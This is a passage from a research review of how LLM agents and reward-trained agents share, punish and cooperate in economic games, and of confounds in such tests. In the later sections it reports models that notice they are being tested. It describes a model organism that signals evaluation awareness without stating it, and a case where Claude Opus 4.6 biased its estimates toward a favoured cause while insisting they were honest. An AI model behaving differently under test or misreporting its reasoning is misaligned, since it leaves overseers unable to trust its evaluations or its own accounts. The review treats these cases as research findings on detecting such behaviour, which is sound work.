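*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the full instructions. They call the subject "the judge" and say that giving Player 2 exactly $15 may be fair, while other divisions are "not absolutely fair". This gives a model good reason to treat $14 very differently from $15. The agent must also give its first emotion ratings, its choice and its second ratings in a single line, and the choice in the sample line is to punish.

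Qwen's behaviour shows that these hints don't determine the result. But they make it hard to tell whether a sharp jump at the first unequal split reflects the model's own standard of fairness or the one in the instructions. A better prompt would describe the payoffs without calling any of them fair, and include an example of each choice.

### Personas and an audience

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o agents punish to improve their reputation. It adapted a human experiment by Jordan and colleagues, in which a player with $10 shares none of it and an onlooker can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. In a second game, a newcomer decides how much money to entrust to the onlooker. The experimenter triples that money, and the onlooker chooses how much to return.

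Personas had little effect on most models' offers in the dictator game, but they reduced punishment. Every agent punished without a persona. With personas, 64.8% punished when the newcomer would learn of it and 48.9% when the choice was private. Concern for reputation would explain this difference of 16 percentage points, about a quarter of the public rate. Cross and colleagues attribute the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness.

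This is a reasonable and testable prediction about people, which was the researchers' aim. It is weaker evidence about what motivates GPT-4o. The same model punished 100% of the time without personas, so the 48.9% rate of punishment in private depends heavily on the personas the researchers gave it. Each agent also had to describe its approach to "trust and fairness in economic decisions vs maximizing your own payoff", and this description became part of the prompt for its choice. An agent that has just described itself as fair may punish in private to be consistent with that description.

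Agents that punished unfairness went on to return about 55% of the money entrusted to them, compared with 45% for those that didn't. People showed a similar difference, at 45% and 37%. This suggests a stable trait in people, but the agents had a persona and a written self-description before they made either decision, which could also explain their consistency.

Newcomer agents trusted punishers more only when the researchers prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was. Without that prompt, they sent about 48% of their money whether or not their partner had punished.

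### Punishment that does not improve cooperation

Cleaner fish benefit from punishing because the offender behaves better afterwards. Economists study the same effect in people with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, including players who contribute nothing. The game shows whether punishment changes behaviour, but punishing a free-rider isn't third-party punishment, because free-riding harms the punisher too.

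In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. In one version, agents could then pay one token to remove three from another agent. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, this option raises final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. With the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

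Part of the reason may be that the models had less to gain from punishing. People's contributions usually collapse over the rounds unless they can punish free-riders. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, and ended between 8 and 16 tokens without any punishment. The models also adapted little to what happened during the game, so punishing one of them had little chance of changing its behaviour.

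The models also often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, apparently to get back at those who punished them, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. He concludes that the pattern is a reflex present from the first round. That holds for two of the three sizes, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, first-round punishment fell more heavily on low contributors. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, also tended to punish low contributors.

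Teo repeated the game with four names for the sanction at four model sizes, keeping its price and effect the same. The table compares the final-round contributions with those in the game without sanctions:

| Model size | Without sanctions | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | −2.20 | −3.21 | −3.65 | −1.91 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | −1.97 | +0.47 | −2.49 | −2.99 |
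| 14 billion | 12.47 | −2.18 | −4.74 | −6.55 | −1.77 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | −0.51 | −2.52 | −2.14 | −0.03 |

No name for the sanction consistently raised or lowered contributions, and "punishment" was often the least damaging. Teo infers that the cost of the sanction, not the word for it, reduces cooperation. But the cost was the same in every column, and at 14 billion parameters the choice of word made a difference of almost 5 tokens. The wording therefore matters, even if nobody can yet predict how. The evidence is stronger that the models failed to match the human increase, since none of the 16 results comes near a gain of 12 tokens.

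When Teo's software couldn't read an agent's decision, it recorded a punishment of zero, which may have weakened the sanctions. The agents may therefore have tried to punish more often than the results suggest.

Groups of models can cooperate without much punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with groups of seven agents. An agent could join a group whose members could reward as well as punish each other. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, slightly more than people, and hardly ever punished. GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.00.

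By contrast, all the GPT-4o agents punished in the experiment by Cross and colleagues. There, an agent that objected to unfairness could only punish or do nothing. There was also less to punish in the public goods game, because no GPT-4o agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

### Do reasoning models punish less?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. They tested five pairs, 100 times each per game. In one game, a player took points from another, gaining 30 while the other lost 50, and the model could spend points to punish the taker. In another, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could spend points to punish the partner.

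The table gives the share of trials in which each model punished:

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Partner gave the model nothing | Player took from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
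| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

The reasoning models also cooperated less in every pair and in all three cooperation games. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and o1 in 20%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that reasoning models contributed less on average.

To check whether reasoning itself was responsible, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before playing the public goods game. When it reasoned in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence than a comparison of two different models, though the model's final step in an example they give included "maximizing self-interest". Step-by-step reasoning may lead a model to treat the game as a textbook problem in which selfishness is the right answer.

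The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Li and Shirado say in their summary that reasoning models consistently enforce norms less. But when a player took points from someone else, the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished that player slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts did.

Liu and colleagues found that both of their reasoning models punished much more than people did. This is compatible with Li and Shirado's finding, because Li and Shirado compared reasoning models with other models, and a reasoning model can punish less than other models and still more than people. The two studies also agree about particular companies' models. DeepSeek-R1 punished very readily in both, and OpenAI's reasoning models punished less than its older models without reasoning.

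The researchers differ more in how they interpret a drop in punishment. Li and Shirado see it as calculated greed. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models took cost into account more than other models did, and regard this as a step towards human behaviour. By that standard, o1's rate of 59% might be an improvement on GPT-4o's 98%, as it is closer to the two thirds of people who punished in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. Varying the cost of punishing would help to tell these interpretations apart. A model that punishes when it is cheap but not when it is expensive is weighing the cost, while one that rarely punishes even when it is free may not object to the offence.

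All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

In Li and Shirado's table, nine of the ten models punished less often when they were the victim than when someone else was, and none punished more often, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. GPT-4o punished in 13% of trials when it was the victim and in 98% when someone else was. People in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments showed the opposite tendency, and Riedl's chimpanzees punished only thefts of their own food. Post-training may have taught assistants to object to mistreatment of others while making few demands for themselves. However, the offences also differed between the games, and taking someone's points is worse than failing to return a favour. To tell whether the victim or the offence explains the gap, an experimenter would have to use the same theft in both games and change only the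 victim, as Riedl and colleagues did.

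## Agents trained on reward without human text

A language model that shares or punishes may be copying what people do in its training text, but an agent trained only by reinforcement learning has no such text to copy. It starts by acting roughly at random in a simulated world. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal connections so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. With enough practice, the agent may learn to gather food or clean a river.

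When agents trained without human text share food, they cannot be repeating what people have written about sharing. But their designers choose the reward, and an agent rewarded for sharing will usually learn to share. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether fairness would arise by itself, and are more useful for showing how a known motive affects behaviour.

### Inequity aversion over time

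In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula to the rewards of agents in two games. In each game, five agents moved around a grid and earned 1 point for every apple they ate. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, but an agent earns nothing for removing it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have eaten all its apples. Agents could also fine each other with a beam that took 1 point from the agent using it and 50 from the target.

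The original formula compares final payoffs, but in these games the rewards arrive at different times. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, a step-by-step comparison would put first one and then the other ahead, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades:

e(now) = γλ × e(one step ago) + reward(now)

Here γλ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old rewards fade. If it were 0.9, an apple would still count as 0.35 of a point ten steps later. The agent then learns from this adjusted reward:

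u = own reward − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

The shortfall is how far the agent's running total is below each of the other agents' totals, and the lead is how far it is above them. As before, α is the weight on the shortfall and β is the weight on the lead.

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The β penalty applies at every step until the agent's lead over the others fades. With γλ at 0.9, the leads from a single apple would add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the apple's value, so an agent that ate it while the others got nothing would lose half the apple's value in penalties. The weights are therefore not comparable with those that economists estimate from one-off games.

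The two kinds of aversion helped in different games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning | Small improvement |
| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its lead by cleaning the river, because the others then get more apples. Fining somebody doesn't clean the river, so aversion to being behind didn't help there. In Harvest, agents that were behind fined those that took too much, and the fined agents learned to take less. The fines also destroyed much of what the group gained.

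The inequality penalty also works as an early warning, because it arrives almost at once while overharvesting does its damage slowly. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Later studies found that the same formula can backfire. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used it with seven agents in a version of Harvest. The agents either harvested very little or fired at one another, and finished with an average combined score of −1,935. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, made apples worth three times as much to five of their ten agents. The low earners inevitably fell behind, and the penalty for this led them to stop moving.

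### Combining altruism with fairness

An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's formula never gains from another's success except by reducing an inequality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, wanted agents to benefit directly when others did well, but also to prefer equal outcomes. For two agents, their formula is:

value = [w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

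Here w is the weight on the agent's own rewards. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. The formula uses each agent's future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past rewards.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set w to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. Applying the formula to a division of 20 points shows what each part does:

| Agent keeps / other gets | Value with altruism only (ρ = 1) | Value with both (ρ = 0.2) |
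|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 / 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0 / 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

With altruism alone, the agent does best by giving everything away. With both parts, it does best by keeping about a quarter, which is more generous than an equal split.

The researchers compared pairs of these agents with pairs of inequity-averse agents. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in 9 out of 10 training runs, compared with 2 out of 10 for the inequity-averse pairs. Selfish pairs always ended up with one cleaner and one free-rider. In the normal version, both agents learned to clean in 6 runs, compared with 3 for the inequity-averse pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stronger altruism increased total cleaning, and a stronger fairness preference divided the work more evenly.

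In Harvest, agents trained with the combined formula earned 0.72 points per step. Inequity-averse agents earned 0.43, less than the 0.49 that selfish agents earned. But this comparison used only one training run. It also tested the agents in pairs, which is a poor test of inequity aversion, because Hughes and colleagues designed that method for larger groups in which one agent can police several others. Wei and colleagues describe tuning the settings of their own formula, but not the weights of the inequity-averse agents. The new formula may well be better, but these results don't establish by how much.

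### Seeing a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, studied agents that have to keep their own energy near a target level. They based the simplest version on experiments in which capuchins shared food through a mesh. One agent always has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that can't get food on its own. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and then stays hungry until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

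The agent earns reward by reducing its "drive", a measure of how far it is from its target. The drive is about 0.05 when the agent is fed and 3 when it is hungry. In some versions, the researchers coupled it to the partner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

A hungry partner raises the agent's drive by about 1.5, half as much as the agent's own hunger would. The agent can lower its drive again by passing food to the partner.

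Uncoupled agents rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. Coupled agents that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, even when the partner didn't need it. Coupled agents that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. The same difference between coupled and uncoupled agents appeared in a five-square corridor and in an open field where either agent could be injured.

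Yoshida and Man worked out from the rules of the game that eating is always best for the agent's own energy. An uncoupled agent therefore has no use for information about its partner, so it isn't surprising that seeing the partner's need had no effect. The result shows that information without a motive doesn't produce helping in these agents, but not that an animal has to share another's distress before it will help.

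In a fuller version of the work, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the agent saw its partner's "expression", five numbers that depended on the partner's energy, instead of the energy itself. The agent learned to interpret its own expressions and then applied what it had learned to its partner's. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 350 steps without coupling, 2,147 with coupling alone and up to 2,812 with coupling and a view of the partner's state. Coupled pairs still survived for 1,628 steps even though the agent had not learned to interpret expressions, a result that Yoshida and Man say needs further study.

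### Cutting the link

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the distinction in an agent simple enough to inspect completely. This agent doesn't learn. Sanyal wrote its rules by hand, and a planner simulates possible actions and picks those with the best predicted effect on the agent's own internal state. No part of the score rewards the partner's welfare. The partner's distress affects the choice only by adding to the agent's own:

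coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the episode ended for both agents if the partner starved, which could give even a selfish agent a reason to keep its partner alive. Sanyal also removed this incentive by letting the agent continue after its partner starved.

In a one-step task, the agent had an energy level of 0.55, its partner had 0.20, and there was one item of food. The agent passed the food instead of eating it when λ rose above about 0.91. At a λ of 0.95, passing left the agent with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44, whereas eating would have left them with 0.79 and 0.19. In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. It delivered the food when coupled, but ate it when it could only see the partner's energy.

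Sanyal cut the link between the partner's distress and the agent's own, much as biologists sometimes damage part of a brain (a lesion) to find out what it does. The planner and the available actions stayed the same, but the help rate fell from 1 to 0 in both tasks. A sham lesion, which left the link working, had no effect. When Sanyal kept the link but fed it a false value for the partner's energy, the help rate also fell to 0. So the helping depended on both the link and accurate information about the partner.

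These worlds are very small. Sanyal's are also deterministic (the same starting point always leads to the same result), and 64 repetitions with different random seeds were identical. A help rate of 1 therefore describes a single outcome rather than a tendency to help. Yoshida and Man's worlds include chance, but the simplest has only two actions and four combinations of fed and hungry.

### Checking a test against a known motive

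Researchers have to infer the motives of a monkey or a language model from its behaviour, but they already know the motives of agents trained on reward without human text, because they built those motives in. They could therefore check a behavioural test by building some agents with a concern for others and some without, giving the test to all of them, and counting how often it classified them correctly.

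Existing experiments suggest that a test could easily miss a motive an agent has. When Sanyal made the corridor task more demanding on the agents' energy, no coupling strength up to 1 produced any helping. An observer would have concluded that the agent was indifferent, although the coupling was still in place. Mohamed and colleagues rewarded five agents for one another's success in a version of Cleanup. The group collected more apples than any other, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A test for equal shares would have missed the concern for others that all five agents had.

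The capuchin experiment might also give misleading results. Refusing cucumber widens the gap between an agent's reward and its partner's, so an agent built on Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which penalises such gaps, would accept the cucumber unless refusing led to better rewards later. The test would then classify that agent as indifferent to inequality.

A test can also indicate a motive that isn't there. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained agents to choose between a safe payoff and a gamble for themselves and a partner. They penalised an agent when its gamble went badly for the partner. As the weight on this "guilt" rose from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.118, the share of safe choices rose from 10% to 15%, 40% and 46%. A good test of guilt should produce this pattern, though the results come from only one training run per weight. But an agent that disliked risk and had no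 guilt would also choose the safe payoff. To validate the test, researchers would have to include such agents and check whether their results could be distinguished from those of agents trained with the guilt penalty. Mehta and Shah were instead trying to match the 48% of safe choices that people made.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used agents with known motives to validate an animal test of fairness or helping. Hughes and colleagues came close with three games based on the dictator game, in which two agents in separate rooms could affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents averse to having more than the other pressed it to give apples away, even when that reduced their own supply, while agents averse to having less pressed it to destroy a richer neighbour's apples. Ordinary agents had no reason to press it and did not. The games revealed the built-in motives, but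 the researchers were checking that their formula reproduced human behaviour. They did not report how often an observer would have identified an agent correctly.

The closest study to a validation study is Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave simulated agents private preferences and a level of altruism, defined as the weight on other agents' rewards, then tried to recover both from behaviour alone. This is hard because one action can have two explanations. A cook that keeps passing onions to a colleague may want the colleague to succeed, or may like passing onions. Watching the cook with a second colleague who wants something different helps to separate the two explanations. Animal researchers use a no-need control for much the same reason.

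In randomly generated three-player games, the best method had an error of 0.024 with data from several different groups of agents and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Random guessing would have an error of 1. In a simulated kitchen with three cooks, the error was 0.008 with data from all three pairings and 0.076 with data from one. A second method did almost as well with one group as with several in the three-player games, so varying the groups doesn't always reduce the error this much.

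These results depend on strong assumptions. Altruism is a fixed weight that doesn't vary with the partner, all the agents know one another's preferences, and the form of the motive is specified in advance. Someone testing a chimpanzee or a language model doesn't know what form the motive takes. Animal tests also have to work from a few dozen choices, while Villin and Dimitrakakis used 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each for the three-player games.

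*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) assigned motives to simulated characters in text, then had people read descriptions of the characters' behaviour and choose between two possible motives. The majority verdict matched the assigned motive 96.9% of the time. People can therefore recognise a motive from a description written to express it, but it would be harder to recognise one from a series of button presses, which is closer to the evidence animal researchers have.

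## How training data and prompts can produce fair-looking choices

The designers of an agent trained only on reward know what motive they gave it, but nobody gives a language model a motive so directly. A model that splits $100 evenly with a stranger may dislike inequality, though there are at least six other possible explanations. Most of these predict different behaviour in some other situation, so an experimenter can test for them.

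### Recognizing the experiment

A model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the dictator game, covering both what people do in it and what economists say a selfish player should do. A model that recognises the game can therefore look fair because it repeats what people do and offers close to half, or selfish because it repeats the textbook solution and offers nothing.

Cook and colleagues, who disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, compare a model in this position to an economics student. When they gave models a job-search problem, many immediately identified it as the McCall search model, which is standard in labour economics.

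*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether language-model agents reproduce famous psychology findings, in 41,904 trials across seven paradigms. One effect never appeared. Some others appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the agents were reciting a result.

The simplest check is to ask the model which experiment the prompt resembles. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of rules for simulating societies with language models, tells researchers to find out whether a model can infer the aim of their study. A model may recognise a famous set-up even when the prompt is carefully neutral. The question should come in a separate session, because asking it before the choice would reveal that the prompt is based on an experiment. If the model can't name the experiment even when asked, recognition probably didn't drive its choice, but a correct answer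 doesn't show whether the model used that knowledge when choosing.

Disguising the game helps, but a disguise can also change the moral situation, as the currency trade did. Another option is to keep the sharing and change the payoffs so that the fair answer moves. Suppose the model divides $100 with a player who already has e dollars more than it does. If the model gives away x, it ends up with 100 − x more than it started with, and the other player ends up e + x above the same starting point. Equal totals therefore require

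x = (100 − e) / 2

When a model splits $100 with another player, it can equalize their totals by giving $20 if the other player starts $60 ahead, or $80 if the model does. A model that repeats the familiar even split would give $50 both times. A model that wants equal totals would give 50 cents less for every extra dollar the other player already has, which would be hard to explain as a memory of the standard game. Always giving $50 is less conclusive, since some fair-minded people would also split the new money evenly and ignore what each player already had.

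### Giving answers that people approve of

Developers often train a model on examples of good answers before rewarding it for preferred ones in post-training. An offer to split money evenly sounds better than an offer to keep it all, so a model could learn to make fair offers because they earn approval.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much models skew their answers to personality questionnaires towards what sounds good. They gave nine models personas with known personality profiles, so they knew what honest answers would look like. The bias was large when the models rated statements one at a time. It shrank substantially when they had to choose between two equally attractive statements, and their answers still largely matched the intended profiles.

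A fairness test could use the same method, offering a choice between splitting a sum evenly and giving more to the poorer player. Both options sound considerate, so a model that chose only by what sounds good would have little basis for picking one over the other.

The more direct test is to compare models before and after post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs, each made up of a "base" model, which had no post-training, and a post-trained one. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible choices in games with the choices people had made, rather than having the models play. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about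 four times as often as the base model.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards how people should behave, and so away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over several rounds. But "should" can refer to the kind choice or the game-theoretic one. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which is often selfish. The results therefore show a shift towards game-theoretic answers at least as clearly as a shift towards kind ones.

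Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, had the models play. They took seven families of small open-weight models and tested each at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. The table gives average cooperation rates when the agents could see the last 40 rounds, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation:

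| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Holding back from a shared resource | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteering for a job that only one needs to do | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 81% | 85% |

Post-training lowered cooperation in every game, so approval did not simply make these models more cooperative. Post-training also made the models react more strongly to a long record of past rounds. When the agents could see 40 rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after training on examples and 11 after the final stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one agent stops cooperating, another may respond by stopping too, and that post-training may make agents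 quicker to stop or slower to forgive.

The base models may have been less generous than they look. They gave up some of their own payoff to benefit others in 53% to 54% of decisions, whatever the payoffs were, which is close to chance. In a single decision about the shared pot, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on examples, but the difference disappeared in repeated play. Approval may therefore matter most in one-off choices, which most fairness tests use, although the differences in the other one-off games were small and inconsistent.

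Comparing models from different companies gives a rough idea of what post-training does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models coordinated with a partner about equally well, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

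Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3. Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models, because a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than size, generation or reasoning ability did. Size still matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Developers also differ in their initial training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

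These results count against a simple version of the approval explanation. All of these companies presumably reward answers that people like, yet their models differ enormously. The differences may depend on which answers each company rewards and how much it also rewards winning or solving problems.

A high cooperation rate can also hide a selfish strategy. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, then never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but admits they may not have reasoned about the end of the game.

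### Noticing that it is a test

A model that doesn't recognize the dictator game may still detect that it is being tested. Players called A and B, round sums of money and a strict answer format suggest an experiment. People often behave better when they think someone is watching, and a model that learned from people might do the same. Cook and colleagues cite a study by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and less neurotic when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. That study concerned self-descriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model divides money.

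An experimenter could tell the model in half of the runs that it is taking a test and say nothing in the other half. If its offers rise when it hears about the test, awareness is affecting them. But finding no difference would prove little, because the model may suspect a test anyway. Suppose that it gives $50 when it suspects one and $20 when it doesn't, and that it already suspects one in 90% of ordinary runs. Its average gift in those runs would be

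0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = $47

Telling it about the test would raise the average by only $3, although awareness changes its behaviour by $30.

A better test would hide the choice inside ordinary work, as the travel-booking test with the elephant rides did. A search of its transcripts found no sign that any model had recognised it as a test, but a model could have done so without writing it down.

### What written reasoning leaves out

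Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for phrases such as "this is the dictator game". Finding one is good evidence that the model recognized the game, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

Most of the internal calculation behind a model's words never appears in its text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model designed to show this problem. Whenever the model takes a prompt to be a test, it adds a marker to its answer that has no prior connection with testing, and it never mentions the test. Readers who don't know about the marker will miss the model's awareness of the test. Researchers can use the marker to check whether a proposed detection method works.

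A model can also deny in writing that something influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told the model that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would lead to a donation to a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause.

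The good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. Its successive estimates were 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and 36 million, and it kept insisting that it was giving an honest figure. A Qwen model wrote openly that its number should support the good cause. Betley and colleagues detected the bias by reversing the rule and comparing the estimates, a method that works whether or not a model admits to being biased. For the Claude models, they mostly had only summaries of the reasoning, which can leave out still more, though they checked the full text in some cases.

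A model's written reasoning is still useful for predicting its choices. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, found that eight older models were more likely to choose prosocially when their reasoning mentioned fairness, altruism or cooperation. But the reasoning may not show what caused the choice. A model that recognized the dictator game might both write about fairness and split the money evenly because it had read that people split it evenly.

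### Playing a part

A language model can continue a story about a miser as easily as one about a saint, so its choice may reflect the character it is playing. A single word can specify that character. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of dictator-game prompts that differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. If a model gives away $80 after reading the word "generous", it may only be following instructions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that one sentence describing a persona could erase, weaken or reverse a psychological effect, depending on the effect.

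Post-training teaches a model to answer as a helpful, polite assistant even without a persona prompt, and such an assistant would probably suggest an even split. So there may be no neutral condition in which a model answers as itself. An experimenter can still give the model many different roles and see which choices stay the same.

Some even splits persist when a model's role changes. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave models greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and had them play the ultimatum game. In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 4.8 played the proposer with a greedy belief. It still offered half to greedy and fair responders, but kept about 90% with a selfless one. The researchers treat the even splits as a failure to follow the assigned belief. But the splits could equally be sensible greedy play, because a greedy or fair responder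 might reject a low offer and a selfless one probably wouldn't.

A model may also make the same choice in every role because it is bad at acting. The experimenter therefore needs a second task to check whether the model is playing the role. For example, a model playing a ruthless trader should drive a hard bargain over a used car. If it does that and still gives half of the $100 to a stranger who can't refuse, role-play becomes a less likely explanation for the even split.

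### Wording and the order of the options

Some influences on a model's choices have nothing to do with fairness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, and these changes affected their choices only when two options were almost equally attractive.

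The formula that turns a model's internal scores into choices explains why. With two options and a standard amount of randomness, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

Here d is how much more the model favours A on its merits, and b is the advantage that A gets from its position. If b is 0.5, an otherwise indifferent model (d = 0) will choose A 62% of the time instead of 50%, while a model that strongly prefers A (d = 3) will choose it 97% of the time instead of 95%.

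This experiment was about risk, but its result also matters for the prosocial choice test. The order of the options could easily hide a model's weak preference for helping, or make it seem to have one when it doesn't, just as a chimpanzee's habit of choosing the same position could.

Wording can matter as much as order. Renaming a fine changed how much Teo's agents contributed to a shared pot. In *Outraged AI*, asking models about their emotions made them punish more.

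Experimenters can deal with order by showing each option equally often in each position. Wording is harder, because there are endless ways to describe a game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method, using seven tasks that include the dictator and ultimatum games. The researchers fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions of a game, then compare its accuracy on a new description with that of a formula fitted to the new description itself. If the first formula predicts almost as well, the model responds to payoffs in much the same way under the new description as under the earlier ones. But a model that always says "half" would pass easily, so this check works best when the experimenters also vary the payoffs in ways that change which answer is fair.

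### When generosity is free

Tests in which a model loses nothing by giving can greatly exaggerate its social preferences. The best evidence comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026). The study adapts the minimal-group experiment, in which psychologists sort people into groups on a trivial basis and see whether they favour their own.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions, some with the record of those rounds in view and some without. In one version of these decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

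Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to its own side minus the number it gives to the other. Chen measured the effect of the group label alone by withholding the record and comparing decisions with the labels visible and hidden. Twelve OpenAI models showed a clear label effect in the version where agents could not keep points. The median effect among these models fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agents could keep points.

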